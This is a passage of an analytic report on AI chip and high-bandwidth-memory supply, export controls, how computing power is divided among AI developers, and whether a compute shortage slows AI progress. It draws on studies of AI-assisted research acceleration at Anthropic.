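A memory maker's share price can halve even if investors expect the shortage to last two more years. Suppose the company earns 100 in each year of shortage and 10 in each normal year, and investors value it on its total earnings over the next ten years. If they cut the shortage they expect from five years to two, that total falls from 550 to 280, or by 49%. The fall in SK hynix's shares is therefore consistent with a shortage that lasts until late 2028, and so with most of the contracts.

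A glut could develop even if AI spending only stopped growing. If suppliers expand by 50% a year for two years to match customers' forecasts, capacity reaches 2.25 times its starting level. Even if demand begins 30% above capacity, steady purchases would then use only 58% of the expanded capacity. Demand also comes from few buyers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. The Bank of Korea estimated that if the American technology companies cut back, South Korea's exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by up to $100 billion, about a tenth of what the country was on course to export that year.

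Others think the greater danger is too little supply. Elly Rostoum argues this for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), because demand for AI computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Demand has exceeded expectations. CNAS notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, which nobody planning a fab in 2023 could have allowed for. But growth this unpredictable can't be relied on to continue. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks of the present shortage.

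A shortage through 2027 looks nearly certain, because almost no new plant can add much supply before then and only a sudden collapse in orders would end it. A shortage in 2028 is still more likely than not, but the risk of a glut rises from that year on, as several new fabs reach volume production, including Samsung's P5 and TSMC's in Tainan and Japan. Predictions for 2030 are guesses about demand, which suppliers have no special knowledge of.

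### Export controls

New government rules can upset a forecast, and buyers who expect a rule distort the figures before it arrives. In July 2023 Patel and colleagues reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was supposedly ordering more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips as Chinese companies stocked up ahead of tighter American controls. Chinese buyers also stockpiled memory before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Epoch AI lists this as one possible reason for the HBM that the four chip designers it tracks did not buy. Those designers took about two-thirds of the market in 2024. Had that share held in 2025, about $12 billion of HBM would have been left for other buyers, but the others' share fell to about 15% in the first quarter and to a few per cent by the fourth.

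Stockpiling before the deadline makes lasting demand look larger than it is. Afterwards, Chinese chipmakers can keep building accelerators from stock, so their output may not fall as soon as their purchases do.

A change in export rules can leave a company with chips it cannot sell. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to export the chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had committed to buy. Those chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging, so a count of components would have included them as normal production.

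The more powerful H200 went through several reversals in four months, according to IFP. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales of up to half the volume shipped to American customers, and required exporters to certify that they were not taking supply from those customers. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia made about 250,000 more, but in early March, while still waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, it moved the capacity to Rubin. In mid-March Huang said that China had approved the imports and production would restart.

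IFP estimates that every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Both chips use eight-high stacks of HBM3E, six in an H200 and eight in a B200, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would equip 75,000 B200s. By this measure, the 250,000 extra H200s displace about 190,000 B200s. The estimate assumes that HBM3E limits production and that its supply cannot grow. If processor wafers were the limit instead, 100,000 H200s would displace only about 50,000 B200s, because a B200 has two large dies and an H200 has one.

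Selling the 700,000 chips already in stock, by contrast, uses no further capacity. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting them would deprive American customers, who had mostly stopped buying new H200s at the going price. But it could not rule this out, because the Chinese price of about $27,000 was below the $30,000 or more that sellers were asking online, and IFP did not know what large American buyers would pay.

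A new run of H200s would affect Rubin's memory supply more slowly than the B200's. Rubin uses a different generation of memory, HBM4, so Nvidia cannot simply move stacks between it and the H200. SK hynix and Micron make the DRAM dies for both generations on the same processes, but they would have to change their production plans months ahead to shift output from one to the other. A short run of H200s for China would therefore probably not affect Rubin's memory supply, but a steady run would take some of it.

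## What can component forecasts say about AI progress?

From a forecast of memory or wafer output, one can work out roughly how many accelerators the industry will be able to build. Getting from there to what AI models will be able to do takes several more steps. If HBM is the binding constraint, as it seems to have been in late 2025, two formulas cover most of them:

new computing power = HBM made × calculating speed per gigabyte of HBM

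one developer's research computing power = installed computing power × the developer's share × the fraction it keeps for research and training

Installed computing power means all the chips running in data centres, including those from earlier years. How capable a developer's next model is depends on the developer's research computing power and on its algorithms, meaning the methods and data it uses to train models. Any of these factors can change while the others stay the same, so an accurate forecast of HBM output can still lead to a bad forecast of AI progress.

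### How much computing power can the memory support?

Suppose, as an illustration, that world DRAM output grows 20% a year and that HBM's share of it rises from 20% to 30% in one year, about what Samsung expects for wafer capacity in 2027. HBM output then grows

1.2 × (30 ÷ 20) = 1.8 times.

If the share takes two more years to reach 40%, HBM output grows 1.2 × 1.2 × (40 ÷ 30) = 1.92 times over those two years, or about 1.4 times a year. Growth slows because a ten-point gain is a 50% rise from 20% but only a 33% rise from 30%. Once the share stops rising, HBM grows no faster than DRAM as a whole. TrendForce's forecast that HBM will rise from 9% to 13% of all DRAM gigabytes gives a similar first-year result of 1.7 times.

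In May, CNAS estimated that production of AI computing power was more than tripling each year. To sustain that rate in the illustration, chip designers have to get more calculating speed out of each gigabyte of memory. Li and colleagues report a 34-fold rise between 2017 and the Blackwell generation, or growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

| Year of the illustration | Growth in HBM output | Rise in speed per gigabyte needed for threefold growth | Growth in new computing power if speed per gigabyte rises 1.6 times | Growth in installed computing power in that case |
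|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |

The last column assumes that nobody retires a chip and that installed computing power starts at 1.5 times the previous year's production. That ratio follows from an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

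In the first year, designers can sustain threefold growth by raising speed per gigabyte of memory about as fast as they have since 2017. From the second year, they have to raise it much faster or let growth slow. One way to raise it is to put less memory beside each processor, as Nvidia considered for Rubin Ultra. Cutting a GPU from 384 GB to 256 GB raises its speed per gigabyte by half, but this gain can't be repeated.

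Some of the measured gain would also have little practical effect. Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak calculating speed. A chip with twice the speed and the same memory counts double, but it would generate text for users hardly any faster, as in the earlier Rubin example. Training benefits more from the extra speed because the processor works on many tokens each time it reads a parameter.

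Faster memory helps with serving AI models to users. According to CNAS, the total bandwidth of HBM has grown more than fourfold a year, faster than its capacity in gigabytes. Much of the latest gain comes from the switch to HBM4, and HBM4E adds much less.

In 2025, chip designers got around the shortage by taking memory from other buyers. The four largest increased their memory spending 2.6-fold, almost as fast as newly installed computing power, which Epoch AI estimates grew 2.7-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that these four already took over 90% of HBM in 2025, so they cannot do this again on the same scale.

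### Chips sold and chips running

An accelerator adds no computing capacity until it is installed and running. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Faster installation can therefore make up for some missing production. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to first revenue, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Shortening the delay gives a one-time gain, and only to companies that have the electricity to run the chips.

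Companies can also keep old chips longer. Meta has said it will extend the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot get new servers fast enough, according to CNAS. How much this adds depends on how fast the industry has been growing. If the installed total triples every year, chips more than three years old make up 1/27 of it, or about 4%, so keeping them adds little. If the total grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, they make up about 30%. Longer use would therefore help most after a slowdown has lasted a few years.

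Even if production stopped growing, the effects would take time to appear. If chipmakers had made as many accelerators in 2026 as in 2025, installed computing power would still have risen by two-thirds.

### A larger share for the leading developers

The developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which Epoch AI estimates was 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. Much of the rest recommends videos and advertisements, runs smaller companies' models, or serves cloud customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but gave about half of that to its cloud business.

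A leading developer can therefore grow faster than the industry for some years:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's example, two developers together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If world growth slows and theirs doesn't, they reach that share much sooner.

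| World growth per year | Years until the two developers hold 50% | Years until they hold 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.2 times | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 times | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A slowdown in chip production would thus affect the leading developers later than everyone else, but it would also make them run out of room to grow sooner. Both 50% and 80% are optimistic ceilings, because Google and Meta are unlikely to give up chips that their own businesses need.

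Some owners will rent out their chips for a high enough price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. That was more than Anthropic had spent on computing in all of 2025. Anthropic had probably ended 2025 with the equivalent of a little over a million H100s, so the contract could raise its computing power by more than a quarter without any new wafers.

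Once the leaders can no longer increase their share of production, they can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending must grow about 3.1-fold each year to quadruple computing power annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly 9% of today's world output, and the forecast rise in HBM prices would increase these amounts further. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace could last only if AI greatly sped up the world economy.

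### Does a chip shortage limit progress?

CNAS calls chip production "a significant bottleneck on AI progress for 2026", and possibly for years afterwards. A company that lacks computing power must restrict its customers, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Each costs it money or slows its next model. CNAS makes a convincing case that chip production limits how many data centres companies can equip. Its case that this limits AI progress is weaker, because it lists what companies give up but does not measure how much less capable their models become.

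Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave the question more open in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. Their summary gives data and energy as examples of what could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research as an example of what could speed it up.

CNAS is mainly concerned with the total number of chips over the next year or so, and Bengio and colleagues with the most capable models until 2030, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Total supply can fall far short of demand while the largest training runs keep growing, as long as the leading developers take a larger share. By the formula above, that could last until about 2030 if world computing power keeps tripling each year, but only until 2027 or early 2028 if growth falls to 2.2 times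 a year. After that, CNAS's warning would apply to the most capable models too.

In the meantime, the shortage falls on everyone else. CNAS compares the $30 million that Congress approved for a national programme giving researchers access to AI computing with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026, about 23,000 times as much.

Chinese developers face a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a leading developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, a rival with a tenth as much has about what the leader had 20 months earlier. The rival's models may be less than 20 months behind, because it can learn from published methods or train on the leader's answers (distillation). Epoch AI judges open models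 such as DeepSeek's to be "not too far behind" in quality. A world total for HBM or wafers therefore gives little idea of how countries will compare, because that depends on who can buy the chips and how much a company with few chips can copy from one with many.

### Training models or serving customers

A developer also has to divide its computing power between serving customers and doing research and training. If its total doubles and it raises the share for research and training from 50% to 60%, the computing power for research and training grows by a factor of 2.4, and the computing power for customers by only 1.6. Anthropic has already imposed stricter limits on how much customers can use Claude at busy times, according to CNAS. A developer cannot keep restricting its customers for long, because they pay for the next year's chips.

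The division between research and use is also becoming less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made models better at mathematics, science and programming by letting them do more work before they answer. That part of a model's ability uses up chips every time somebody asks a question. AI research now uses chips in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, gives a simple formula for the number of "effective researchers" that AI supplies:

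effective researchers = computing power for running models × a quality factor that rises with the models' ability

For a given model, a company needs twice as many chips to run twice as much AI research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the cost of those chips as a research expense, much like salaries. A developer that is short of chips is therefore short of AI research labour, unless its models improve enough to compensate.

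### What happens if computing power grows more slowly?

The most direct estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by "time horizon", a metric from the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. The argument has three steps:

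1. A model's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how efficient the algorithms are.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if experiments keep getting bigger or more numerous.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant fraction of a developer's research computing power.

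Slower growth in computing power slows both training and the improvement of algorithms. If computing power grows at half the rate, so does the time horizon, which then doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

To test the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. If the theory is right, each family should show the same straight-line relationship between time horizon and computing power on a logarithmic scale. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for models with too little training data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. There were only 30 data points, most of the time horizons were inferred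 from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks is seven years. More ambitious milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

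Those dates are already outdated. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, reports that the time horizon of the most recent models doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Faster progress before 2028 means that more milestones arrive before the slowdown. It also weakens the theory that the time horizon always moves in proportion to computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, only a little faster than before, while the time horizon grew twice as fast as before.

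AI progress may depend on researchers' labour as well as experiments, a possibility Whitfill and colleagues consider in an appendix. Suppose that training and algorithms contribute equally to progress and that research depends equally on labour and experiments. If labour grows a fifth as fast as computing power, halving the growth of computing power slows progress by 47%. If AI systems do enough of the research for labour to grow as fast as computing power did before the slowdown, and labour keeps up that pace, progress slows by 38%. To cancel out the slowdown, AI would have to make research labour grow much faster than it did before.

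### Can better algorithms replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the smallest-input rule for accelerators also applies to research, and extra researchers are useless without more computing power for their experiments. If it is high, a company with enough good researchers can manage with few chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first empirical estimate for leading AI companies. In its basic model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, but the elasticity falls to about zero when the model accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

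Whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments is therefore decisive. If results from small models carry over to large ones, research depends much less on chips. A third model, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed, lies between the extremes and makes the speed of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

| Increase in research labour | Increase in research computing power | Progress if neither can replace the other | Progress under Greenblatt's formula |
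|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | none | no faster | 1.5 times as fast |
| 10 times | none | no faster | 3.5 times as fast |
| 10 times | 3 times | 3 times as fast | 5.8 times as fast |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways better models can also loosen the limit. More efficient models let the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable models leave fewer research tasks that only people can do. The paper also allows for duplicated work, so doubling the amount of research less than doubles the speed of progress.

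Measurements of past software progress do not settle the matter. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the progress may come from better training data. Some may come from a few changes that help mainly in large training runs, in which case developers would need more chips to benefit from their discoveries.

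Changes of method can speed up AI progress. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others on three measures, while a fourth showed no acceleration. But reasoning models also use much more computing power per answer, so they weakened the link between training chips and ability partly by using more chips to serve users.

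### Faster progress during the shortage

AI companies complained of a chip shortage throughout 2026, but at least one of them improved its models faster than before. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined data on unreleased models. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

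The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

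The index could also exaggerate the change because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Some acceleration still seems likely, since the main estimate and most of the alternatives show one, but its size is much less certain.

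METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's model progress to AI that helps the company's staff, and it is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds, however, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If METR is right, a forecast of accelerator output would have missed most of the change, because the number of chips used for training grew no faster than before.

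Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's statement about training leaves out the chips that run experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power. If Anthropic did so, then by Greenblatt's formula labour would account for only 55% of the speed-up that METR credits to AI, or about 44% of the total, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share was below half. This is a plausible account of how a company would behave, but it relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the public version of METR's findings does not contain the figures that would confirm it.

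Reports from inside Anthropic are consistent with some limit of this kind. Staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold rise in labour would make progress almost four times as fast without more chips, which is more than METR thinks likely. METR gives these surveys very little weight, and the staff may have overestimated their gains. But a shortage of computing power for experiments would also explain why such large personal gains only doubled the pace of progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, was more cautious. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, from which Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Under the formula, doubling output makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling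 the speed of progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much output.

The shortage was also a mild test of how limited supply affects AI progress. Production of AI computing power was still growing about threefold a year, and buyers called it a shortage because they wanted even more. Anthropic did better than most, with its spending on computing reportedly doubling from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, so its progress is weak evidence about a developer whose supply stopped growing.

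METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in its view of these limits, which had changed several times during the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads the findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year, with no clear bottleneck in the way. That reading puts more weight on METR's failure to find a bottleneck than METR does.

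It is also too early for the 2026 shortage to have fully affected AI models. The newest models that METR examined finished training between July and October. An accelerator whose wafers entered the fab in January 2026 would have been finished around July and taken weeks or months more to install, so it could have contributed little to those models. Any shortfall in the wafers and memory made during 2026 will mostly affect models trained in 2027, when Anthropic may also be less able to take chips from others.
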